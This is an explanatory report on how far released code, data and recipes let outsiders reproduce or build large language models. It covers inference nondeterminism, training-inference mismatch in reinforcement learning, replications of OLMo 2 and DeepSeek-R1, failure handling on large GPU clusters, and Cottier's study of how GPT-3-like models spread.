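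DeepSeek charges for access to its models, but other companies can host the same models and compete on price. Liang told investors that this didn't hurt DeepSeek, because it sets its prices so that new servers pay for themselves in about ten months. He described this as roughly a sixfold profit, which is about what servers would bring in over five years relative to their cost. If DeepSeek charged a hundred times its costs, he said, a less efficient host with costs 20 times as high could still undercut it. At DeepSeek's actual prices, such a host would lose money.

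This depends on how inefficient the other hosts are. A host whose costs were only three times DeepSeek's could match its prices and still profit. 刘 (2026), in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, reports Liang's reply that running an open model as cheaply as DeepSeek does takes a lot of work, and that few companies are both willing and able to do it.

Five months after that meeting, DeepSeek made the work easier by releasing DeepInfer, its production inference engine. A company concerned only with protecting its cost advantage would hardly have released it. But DeepSeek held back the cache-management code, which does much to let it serve long requests cheaply. Its engineering reasons may well be genuine, because it withheld the whole engine on similar grounds in 2025 and later released most of it.

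## Whether released code lets others reproduce a result

Released code helps science only if outsiders can use it to obtain or check published results. Researchers use "reproduce" for three goals, which require different things besides code. An identical re-run yields the same weights or answers, bit for bit. A statistically equal result differs in detail but stays within the range the original developer would get by repeating the work. In an independent replication, another group tests the same claim by its own means.

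| | Identical re-run | Statistically equal result | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The same text in the same order | The same text | Comparable text |
| Configuration | Every setting | Every setting that affects learning | The main choices |
| Random seeds | The same | Several different ones, to measure the spread | Any |
| Software | The same versions, including kernels | Any version that computes the same thing | Preferably the group's own |
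| Hardware | The same chips in the same arrangement | Any with enough precision | Any |

Google's retraining of Olmo 3 was close to an independent replication, because Google used Ai2's data but its own framework and chips.

Meeting all the listed requirements may not be enough for an identical re-run. A seed sets the starting point of a random-number generator, for example, but the numbers drawn during a run can also depend on how the machines divide the work. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) argues that disclosing every component doesn't guarantee that a user can rebuild the same weights. Hatta wants AI developers to adopt "reproducible builds", a practice from free software in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. This would prove that published weights came from the stated data and code. Where reproducible builds would take too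 many resources, Hatta proposes that developers state how large a numerical difference they accept and which statistical test they use to judge it.

### Why the same code gives different answers

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test in which adding eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different totals, though their true sum is zero.

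Thinking Machines Lab found that a common explanation for varying answers is mostly wrong for inference. According to that explanation, a chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds up their results as they arrive. But repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gives the same bits every time.

The usual cause is variation in batch size, the number of requests the engine processes together. With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add their partial totals. That changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can't see or control.

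The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. It set the temperature to zero, so the engine always picked the most probable token and every answer should have been the same. The lab got 80 different answers. They all matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The model chooses each token based on the text before it, so one different token can make the rest of the answer very different.

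Others may be able to confirm a benchmark score even if they can't reproduce the individual answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through the SGLang engine at three levels of load. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the text of the response changed on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

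Models that reason at length are more sensitive to small rounding differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that such differences in early tokens can change the model's chain of reasoning and affect its accuracy. Changing the batch size, the number of chips or the chip version can cause these differences.

### The cost of identical answers

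A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Attention is the hardest operation to make batch-invariant, because a long text may need several cores. A standard kernel divides the text evenly into however many pieces will keep the chip busy, for example 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With batch-invariant kernels throughout, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

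In a speed test with an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip, the standard vLLM engine took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The deterministic version took 42 seconds, 62% longer. The lab published its kernels, and the developers of SGLang adopted them within two weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM now has a similar mode. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, it is still in beta, but developers have tested it on dozens of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

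Larger models under realistic traffic can slow down much more. Xin and colleagues served models with 30 and 70 billion parameters on four H100 chips. Depending on the load, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The gaps were largest when servers were overloaded and their queues kept growing.

Both engines are slower because they use only one cautious kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that answers vary because the engine switches between kernels, or between settings of one kernel, as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine this choice, after testing which ones suit the expected traffic. It took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard engines. *DeepSeek-V4* also reports minimal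 overhead from DeepSeek's own batch-invariant, deterministic kernels, which cover pretraining, post-training and inference.

The speed penalty therefore looks temporary, but reproducing a result bit for bit still requires matching equipment. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results only when the chip model, software versions, number format and degree of tensor parallelism are the same. Detent has much the same limit. A university whose chips differ from the developer's generally can't expect matching bits, even with all the code.

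Training is harder to repeat than inference because it includes a backward pass. In that pass, common attention kernels add results in whatever order the cores finish, and preventing this makes them slower. But LMSYS reports two reinforcement-learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with identical curves. To get them, the engineers went back to an older version of the attention kernel, turned on Megatron's deterministic mode, made the chips always use the same algorithm to combine results, and set several other options in the surrounding software. Such options are often set outside a project's main configuration file, so a developer could publish all the training code and still omit them.

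### When the trainer and the inference engine disagree

Rounding can also determine whether a training run works. In reinforcement learning, an inference engine such as vLLM generates the answers, and a separate training framework updates the weights. Both load the same weights but use different kernels, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Engineers call this the training-inference mismatch. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny change in the router's scores can send a token to different experts.

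Many reinforcement-learning methods assume that the model being trained produced the answers. If a token has a probability of 20% in the trainer but 10% in the inference engine, it appears in the sampled answers half as often as the trainer's probability implies. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies the token's influence by the ratio of the two probabilities, which here is two. Thinking Machines Lab found that a run without this correction collapsed partway through, while a run with it trained smoothly, as did a run in which the trainer and the engine matched exactly.

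*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the clearest test of the mismatch. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine that uses the trainer's own model code and batch-invariant kernels so that both programs calculate identical probabilities. The researchers trained the same models with VeXact and with vLLM, keeping everything else the same. In one vLLM run, the average mismatch was small, but a few tokens were almost 2.7 times as probable in one program as in the other.

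In the largest experiment, the researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems. They used 64 H100 chips and a simple method that draws on each batch of answers for only one update. They tested the model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems.

| Run | Training reward | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline that began after step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
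| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. GRPO makes several updates from each batch. The training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. When they used vLLM and had the trainer recalculate each token's probability, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and eventually collapsed to near zero.

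Using vLLM's probabilities as the reference prevented the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The updates still improved the answers as calculated by the trainer, but those improvements didn't always carry over to the engine. In a check on the first ten training steps, 17.3% of token probabilities in the engine moved the wrong way after an update, compared with none when using VeXact.

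The GRPO result held for three random seeds, but the 30-billion-parameter experiment used only one. Nearly all the tasks were mathematical. Xin and colleagues found the same pattern with other software. In their test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the AIME 2024 score fell from 29.2% to 8.5% with the standard engine. Training stayed stable with Detent, but each token took 1.18 times as long.

Exact agreement is one of several remedies. The VeXact researchers got results with vLLM close to those of exact agreement by limiting the weight of badly mismatched tokens and discarding answers with too much mismatch overall. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as an optimisation problem because it grows as training proceeds, and controls it by repeatedly halving the learning rate. This is compatible with the VeXact result, since a run that collapses because of the mismatch at one learning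 rate might remain stable at a lower one.

Many systems add a further complication by letting the engine generate answers with slightly outdated weights while the trainer continues updating the model, which saves time. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the effects of old weights from those of rounding and finds that a correction for one can fail for the other.

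All this makes published reinforcement-learning results hard to reproduce. A group that tries a new algorithm with a different inference engine might see its run collapse and wrongly blame the algorithm. To avoid this mistake, it needs to know which engine, version and number format the original developers used, and which corrections they applied.

### Re-running an open model

Ai2's older OLMo 2 models are a good test of what a complete release makes possible. After pretraining the 1-billion-parameter version on 4 trillion tokens, Ai2 trained it on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the whole mid-training stage at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. They wanted to know whether one can tell from a finished model that it was trained on a particular document.

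The researchers started from Ai2's checkpoint, which included the optimiser state, and used the published seed to reconstruct the order of 12.2 million pieces of text. They then replaced 0.2% of the pieces with their own documents. These came from pairs of similar documents, and a coin flip decided which of each pair to insert and which to hold back. Ai2's original run served as the control because it used the same text in the same order, except for the replaced pieces.

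Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average than those of its held-back partner. That effect is too small to attribute to one document by comparing two unrelated models. The held-back partners were also necessary, since even arXiv papers that the researchers never inserted became about 4% more probable per token than in Ai2's run, largely because the model had trained on more papers of that kind.

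The experiment also found that, for detecting whether a model had been trained on a collection of documents, a statistically equivalent reference run worked almost as well as one with the same data order. Ai2 had released mid-training runs from three seeds. To have an 80% chance of detection, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs when the reference was Ai2's run with the same seed, and so the same data order, 14 when it was a run with a different seed, and 87 when it was the checkpoint from before mid-training.

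Other groups have built on the same release. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a method for running many pretraining experiments in a single training run, which the researchers used to train their own variant of OLMo 2 1B. But even a very open release can contain mistakes. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), a re-run of Ai2's post-training at first failed to match the released model, which had started from different weights than those listed in its documentation.

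### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

Hugging Face's *open r1* project aimed to rebuild the training code and data that DeepSeek had withheld. The team planned to start by reproducing the small "distilled" models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning existing open-weight models on R1's answers. It would then reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, and finally the full training sequence from base model to finished reasoning model.

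Hugging Face's *Open-R1* reports that the team began by running DeepSeek's weights on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and obtained the reported scores. In May 2025 the team declared the first step complete with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 350,000 of R1's worked solutions. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* attributes the small differences from DeepSeek's scores to how many answers each team sampled per question. The project has not marked the other two steps as complete.

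Other groups also reproduced the distilled models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares their results. All the models below have 32 billion parameters and started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000, unpublished | 72.6 |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 | About 79,000 | 73.0 |
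| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 |

The AM and Light-R1 models matched DeepSeek's on this test, where each problem is worth 3.3 points. LIMO separately tested how few examples would suffice. Some scores on other tests may be too high, because only the Light-R1 and LIMO reports mention properly removing test questions from the training data, and the Light-R1 team found MATH-500 questions in several open datasets.

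These replications succeeded because DeepSeek had published R1's weights. Anyone with enough hardware could run the model and collect its worked solutions, which replaced the private training examples. The replications confirm that DeepSeek's distillation method works, but they show little about how R1 acquired its abilities, since every copy was trained on R1's output. Outsiders knew the algorithm and the general type of reward used in R1's reinforcement learning, but not the data or settings. Zhang and colleagues thought the best design for both the algorithm and the rewards was still underexplored.

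### Which goals published code serves

Published code is most useful for controlled changes to an existing run, as in the Stockholm experiment. But that experiment also required the data, its order, the checkpoint and the optimiser's state. DeepSeek's libraries alone wouldn't be enough for a similar experiment on V3.

Independent replication depends least on the original code, and using it can even be a disadvantage. If a bug in the data pipeline inflated a score, another group that runs the same pipeline will probably reproduce the error. Because Google used a different framework, its retraining was a better check on Olmo 3 than another run of Ai2's code would have been. The original code is still useful when two groups get different results, because they can compare their programs to look for the cause.

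An identical re-run matters for auditing, though most scientific claims don't need one because they should hold with a different seed or chip. If a developer secretly trained on a few extra documents, an outsider who repeated the run with only the disclosed data would probably get about the same benchmark scores and notice nothing. Even with Ai2's same-seed run for comparison, Banaei and colleagues identified only 4% to 31% of the inserted documents, depending on the method, when they allowed false alarms on 1% of the other documents. A bit-for-bit match would be much stronger evidence that the developer had disclosed everything.

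Repeating all of a frontier model's training for an audit would be far too expensive. Hatta suggests that third parties rebuild only parts of it. They could start from one saved checkpoint and check that they arrive at the next. For this, the developer would have to publish the optimiser's state and the exact data order along with the code, and the auditor would need the same kind of chips.

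## What released code leaves out

An outsider who trains a new model has no original run to compare with when something goes wrong. Public repositories cover the calculations in a frontier-class run well, but they contain much less about operating one: which settings suit a particular cluster, how to find a broken chip among thousands, what to do when the training error suddenly climbs, and which ideas have already failed. Technical reports contain a good deal of this knowledge, but a team that learns from a report still has to build the tools itself.

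### How often a large run stops

Most large training systems keep all their chips in step, so one failure stops the whole run and sends every chip back to the last checkpoint. The best-known failure figures come from Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, whose largest version trained for 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's figure of one hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, or roughly 470 over the run.

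Meta's engineers have since published data from a larger cluster. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 chips. If each server holds eight chips, the expected number of hours between interruptions on a cluster of N chips is

24 ÷ (2.3 × N/8,000)

A cluster of 32,000 chips has 4,000 servers, so it should stop 9.2 times a day, or once every 2.6 hours. If failures are independent, the chance of a day without one is about 1 in 10,000.

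The table compares this formula with reports from other clusters. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, recorded 175 incidents in a three-month run of a dense model (one without experts) on 9,600 chips, and 125 in a one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model. Both counts include planned restarts.

| Chips | Expected time between interruptions | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3.4 days | |
| 9,600 | 8.7 hours | About 12 hours (ByteDance, dense) and 6 hours (ByteDance, mixture of experts) |
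| 16,384 | 5.1 hours | 2.8 hours (Llama 3) |
| 100,000 | 50 minutes | 18 minutes (Meta's estimate) |

The rate per server varies severalfold, so a new operator can't simply adopt another company's figure. The table also shows that operators of the largest clusters need this know-how most. Ai2 used 1,024 chips for most of Olmo 3's training, and at that size engineers can deal with an interruption every few days by hand. At 100,000 chips, interruptions come too often for that. Salpekar and colleagues found that a conventional restart takes up to 10 minutes at that scale, which leaves only eight of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. By comparison, the 32,000-chip job spent 95–97% of its time training.

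The remedy is to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups of several thousand chips, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, while the others keep training. The returning group copies the current weights from a healthy group and contributes a gradient of zero to the next update, after which all the groups match again. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall to three minutes and raised the share of time spent on useful work to 80%.

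A checkpoint interval that works in this system could ruin a conventional run. Meta's software saves a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. That is frequent enough when a failed group can copy its state from a healthy one. But with a failure every 18 minutes, a conventional run would usually crash before its next save.

### Finding the broken machine

Hardware faults, most often in the chips' memory, caused 78% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-chip job. Automated systems handled many of them. Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error, was much harder to trace. Numerical faults of this general kind caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Some investigations took several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

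ByteDance found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of silent data corruption. As a last resort, its engineers use a method they call dual-phase replay. With 24 machines, for example, they form six groups of four, run a reduced copy of the job on each group and note which group fails. They then regroup the machines so that no two are together again, and repeat the test. The faulty machine is the only one in both failing groups.

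Across 19 large jobs, Wan and colleagues needed dual-phase replay for only 1.2% of failures. They resolved 33% by removing a machine that real-time checks had flagged, 23% by retrying and 9% by undoing a recent code change.

Another company could copy these rules from the paper. Reproducing the software would take longer, because it has about 40,000 lines of code and relies on ByteDance's internal scheduler and metadata system. Diagnosing failures also takes experience, because one symptom can have several causes. Of 62 crashes from illegal memory access in ByteDance's larger jobs, 41 came from mistakes in the engineers' code and 21 from the infrastructure.

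*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes NCCLX, Meta's communication library for Llama 4, and links to its code. NCCLX can keep exchanging gradients when servers fail, locate faulty hardware, and start a job on 96,000 chips up to 11 times faster than Nvidia's standard library. An operator who uses it still needs a system to supply healthy replacement servers. For smaller operators, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training on 504 chips and covers warning signs before failures, slow checkpoint storage and automatic retries.

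### Tuning a run while it is under way

Engineers keep changing the code during a long run. ByteDance started both of its 9,600-chip runs with a basic version and replaced it repeatedly as its engineers found improvements. Utilisation rose 1.25-fold in the dense run and 1.58-fold in the mixture-of-experts run. Wan and colleagues say that settings chosen in small tests often perform poorly at full scale. A published configuration file may therefore be a good starting point for a different cluster, but its users will probably have to redo much of this tuning.

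They also say that the mixture-of-experts run lost more time to incidents because it needed many custom additions, which caused more code rollbacks and restarts, while the wider community had already optimised the training of dense models. This suggests that public code gradually comes to include operating know-how as more teams use it, and that it leaves out the most for the newest designs.

Checkpointing allows a direct comparison between public and internal software. In a test on 16,384 chips that saved a checkpoint at every step, training ran at 43% of its normal speed with the standard method in Megatron-LM and at 99% with ByteDance's own method. Developers normally save much less often, so the practical difference in speed is smaller, but saving more often reduces the work that must be repeated after each failure.

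### Instability, data and failed experiments

Training can go wrong even when the hardware works correctly. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports two such episodes in Nvidia's training of a model with 550 billion parameters. In one, the error began to rise after about 8 trillion tokens. The engineers had started adding up some gradients in a less precise number format to save time. The part of the model that learned to predict tokens further ahead contributed so little to those gradients that rounding erased its contribution. The engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint, restored the more precise format and continued.

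Nvidia never found the cause of the second episode, at around 16 trillion tokens. Tokens had become very unevenly distributed among the experts, and some internal values had grown sharply, but neither turned out to be responsible. Nvidia avoided the problem by going back to 15 trillion tokens and lowering the learning rate early, then cut the planned length of the run to 20 trillion tokens. The explanation is missing from public code because Nvidia doesn't have it, but other developers can now copy the workaround.

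Reports also describe failed experiments. Nvidia's engineers tried training a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, not just the token the student had chosen, and got worse results on some tests of agents. AMD's engineers found that preference training made their mixture-of-experts model less accurate, though the same recipe caused no such problem in a dense model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* attributes the problem to the settings that spread tokens evenly among experts. With those settings on, 54% of tokens went to a different first-choice expert than before, compared with 5% when they were off. Another team could easily spend weeks discovering this.

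Ai2's staff use other labs' reports in this way. In an Interconnects podcast, Lambert and an Ai2 colleague discuss what it would take to bring an Olmo-style recipe to the frontier, drawing on the colleague's extensive reading of recent technical reports. But companies choose which failures to describe, and nobody outside can tell how many they omit. These omissions may matter a great deal if, as Microsoft AI (2026) argues, progress comes from the ability to keep improving models rather than from any single model. The results of the experiments behind a published recipe are more useful for designing the next model than the recipe itself, which records what worked for one model.

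Data is often missing for legal reasons. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) promised the software, the recipes and all the data that Nvidia has the right to redistribute, which excludes some of the training data. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super Training Recipe*, for a smaller model in the family, warns that users will get different results because the original training included proprietary data. The *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe*, for the larger model, omits the stage that trained the model to handle texts of a million tokens, because the long documents it used aren't public.

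### Why DeepSeek kept its inference engine back

Code written for use inside one company can also be hard to publish. DeepSeek withheld its whole inference engine in April 2025 because the code had diverged from vLLM, depended on internal tools and would have needed more maintenance than a small team could provide. Outsiders would also have found the engine hard to extend, because DeepSeek had customised it heavily for its own models. Running it elsewhere would have required major changes.

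DeepSeek chose to work with existing open projects. It said it would turn reusable features into separate libraries and contribute design improvements and implementation details. It also promised to coordinate with the open-source community and hardware makers before releasing new models, so that outside engines could run them well from the first day.

A contributor to the *DeepSeek-R1* discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum had heard the same from other groups, and argues that teams that work in private and publish only at the end always struggle to make their code useful to others. DeepSeek did release most of a production engine, DeepInfer, 18 months later, so these obstacles were real but not permanent. The 2025 note concerned only inference. DeepSeek's training framework, which is more relevant to building a frontier-class model, is still private.

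### The missing reinforcement learning recipe

Many companies improve open tools privately and keep the results, the opposite of DeepSeek's plan. Lambert described this practice in May 2026 as the current norm. Ordinary open-source software gets better partly because its users find and fix bugs in a shared copy. Private copies weaken that process because their fixes don't reach other users.

Lambert's main example was large-scale reinforcement learning for mixture-of-experts models, for which "no truly open recipe exists". He evidently didn't count *INTELLECT-3* (2025), published five months before, which describes the reinforcement-learning framework prime-rl, including its support for mixture-of-experts models and a hub for sharing training tasks. The situation was already much better for smaller dense models. Ai2 released the whole process for Olmo 3, and Lambert's post on that release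 describes this kind of post-training as increasingly accessible for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

Nvidia came closest to filling the gap in June 2026 with its 550-billion-parameter model. It first trained a student model by reinforcement learning, then trained more than ten specialist teacher models in areas such as software engineering, search and office work. The student generated answers, and the teacher for the relevant area scored each token. Nvidia did this in two rounds, with some new teachers in the second.

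Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* guide to this process is unusually practical. It provides a dataset and a settings file for each stage it covers, along with commands for launching the first stage on 256 servers with four chips each. It warns users about a software build that will fail, and explains how to prepare the roughly 7,800 separate test environments needed to train the software-engineering teacher.

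The guide covers only one round with a handful of teachers, and describes itself as "a runnable reference for the mechanics". Nvidia hasn't released the specialist teachers' weights or the student from the end of the first round, so nobody can repeat the full sequence from public material. A well-equipped lab could train its own teachers in the areas the guide covers. For other areas, such as search and office work, the lab would have to design the training itself.

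Two releases from September 2026 have different gaps. AMD published the complete process for Instella-MoE, including reinforcement learning, but the model has only 16 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning covered only instruction following, and each run used 24 chips. Mercor, a company that supplies training data, documented reinforcement learning on Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 (Mercor, 2026). The training raised the model's score on a test of office work from 16% to 27%. Mercor's script is written for proprietary data, so users have to supply their own tasks in the same format.

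Lambert's remark therefore still holds in December 2026, though less strongly than in May. Outsiders can now get a complete recipe for a small mixture-of-experts model, but only working code and settings for a very large one.

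## Who has trained large models with released code, and what it saved them

If released code spreads the ability to train large models, some developers should have used it to build models that they couldn't otherwise have built. The most thorough search for such cases concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020 without publishing its weights or the software that trained it. In 2022 Ben Cottier traced how other organisations obtained comparable models, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. (Rethink Priorities is a research organisation.)

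### Copies of GPT-3

Cottier read the developers' papers, interviewed or wrote to some of the people involved, and wrote nine detailed case studies, one of them on GPT-3. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, predicted text, and took at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. A wider survey up to September 2022 found 13 such models, including GPT-3.

The table lists the models whose training software he identified. GPT-NeoX-20B and PanGu-alpha fell short of his definition.

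| Model | Developer | Training software | Developer's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed | No |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed | No |
| BLOOM | BigScience, a collaboration started by Hugging Face | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed | No |
| OPT-175B | Meta | Megatron-LM | No |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Nvidia and Microsoft | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed | Yes |
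| PaLM | Google | T5X and JAX | Yes |
| Gopher and Chinchilla | DeepMind, owned by Google | JAX and Haiku | Yes |
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and Chinese research institutes | MindSpore | Yes |

Four of these projects, including Meta's, built on Nvidia's code without Nvidia's involvement. Meta had plenty of engineers of its own, so the code was useful to more than just small groups. But DeepMind, the first developer to beat GPT-3, didn't need it. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, with software from its own parent company. Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google had the engineers, data and chips all along, and were slow mainly because they hadn't realised how much better a larger model would perform.

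Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, either alone or with a university or government body. Shevlane had heard that a high school student with Megatron and enough money could train a model like GPT-2. Cottier repeats this claim for GPT-3, but his survey includes no such case.

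EleutherAI came closest to testing the claim, since it had the free tools but almost no money. Sid Black, its main contributor on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that Megatron and DeepSpeed were frustrating and time-consuming to use and extend, but Megatron was "really fast". The group's chips ran at 38% of their peak speed. Google reported 46% or 58% for PaLM, depending on the measure. A few volunteers with free software therefore reached about 80% or 65% of Google's utilisation.

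GPT-NeoX-20B was still weaker than GPT-3 because the team's chips allowed less than a third as much training. Black estimated a 40–50% chance that the team had the skill to match GPT-3 with enough hardware. Cottier thought this was too confident, since the team never faced the problems that a run of that size would have caused, but he put the chance above 20%.

### What OPT-175B cost

Meta's OPT-175B was the only deliberate copy of GPT-3 that succeeded, and it came 23 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Cottier estimated what each model took to build, and the ranges are his 90% confidence intervals.

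| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from hardware rather than Megatron. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chips and Meta used the newer A100, which could be up to six times as efficient and cost about the same to rent. If Meta got the full sixfold gain, everything else, including better software, accounts for a factor of only about 1.2. If Meta gained less from the chips, the software may have contributed more.

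The smaller team is just as hard to interpret, because Meta's engineers had both Megatron and OpenAI's paper, which gave them the model's dimensions and showed them that the result would be worth the money. Cottier counted the members of each team from lists of authors' contributions, and he treats such counts as uncertain by about half.

Cottier also estimated that compute accounted for 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries in a typical project, with a range of 64% to 98%. At 87%, code that replaced every engineer would have cut that cost by 13%. This understates engineers' importance, because a project can have the money for salaries and still fail to find anyone who has trained a large model. In a rough forecast, Cottier estimated that training had become cheap enough for about 100 more developers to build GPT-3-like models by August 2024 if talent were no obstacle. Because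 talent was an obstacle, he expected 20.

### Skill as a substitute for money

Cottier's model of how skill and money trade off gives a better idea of what efficient code can save. Renting enough A100 chips for GPT-3's training run would have cost about $0.82 million at Google's list price in 2022 if the chips had worked at full speed throughout. The budget a team actually needs is

B = $0.82 million × K × D / U

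where U is utilisation, K is the team's total compute divided by the compute in the final run, and D is the share of the list price that the team pays. A skilled team has a high U and wastes little on failed runs and experiments, so its K is low. It also tends to work for a company that owns its chips, which lowers D. The table applies the formula to three teams that Cottier imagined.

| Team | U | K | D | Budget needed |
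|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading lab | 50% | 2 | 0.30 | $1.0 million |
| A start-up with four experienced engineers | 40% | 4 | 0.35 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them | 30% | 5 | 0.63 | $8.6 million |

The least experienced team needs almost nine times as much money as the leading lab. Higher utilisation accounts for a factor of 1.7 in that gap, cheaper chips for 2.1, and fewer experiments and failures for 2.5. Software that raised the inexperienced team's utilisation to 50% would cut its budget from $8.6 million to $5.1 million. Well-tested code might also prevent some failed runs, but knowing which experiments to skip comes from experience or from other people's papers. Cottier chose plausible inputs rather than measuring them, so the three factors could rank differently in a real project.

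Cottier's overall ranking for Rethink Priorities is consistent with this. He lists compute as the main obstacle to building GPT-3-like models and expertise as the second. Among the things that sped developers up, he ranks publicity about GPT-3 first, donated compute second and open-source training tools third. He also scored the kinds of published material that help outsiders rebuild a private model, and gave software tools the highest score, ahead of research papers, datasets and smaller models.

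None of this shows what would have happened without the free code. No developer in the study trained the same model both with and without Megatron, and the rankings are one researcher's judgement. The survey also omits secret models and abandoned projects. Two of the cases do offer some indirect evidence. EleutherAI got its chips from CoreWeave, and BigScience got about €3 million worth from French research agencies. Both groups had the free software before they had the hardware, and the hardware determined how large a model they could train.

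### Users of released code since 2022

More recent developers have relied on released code to very different degrees. The table lists the training framework for some large open-weight models and a rough estimate of each model's training compute, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. It gives compute as a share of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's and New York's frontier AI laws begin to apply.

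| Model | Training framework | Share of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (Abu Dhabi, 2023) | Its own, private | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China, 2024) | Its own, private, built on PyTorch | 3.3% |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland, 2025) | Nvidia's Megatron-LM | 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 32B (United States, 2025) | Its own, public | 1.1% |
| Marin 535B-A23B (United States, 2026) | Its own, public | 2.5% |

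Apertus fits the second view best. Its developers are Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, which had thousands of modern Nvidia chips but had never trained a model of this size. According to the model's documentation, they used Megatron-LM and 4,096 chips to train it on 15 trillion tokens. Without a free framework, they would have had to write or buy one.

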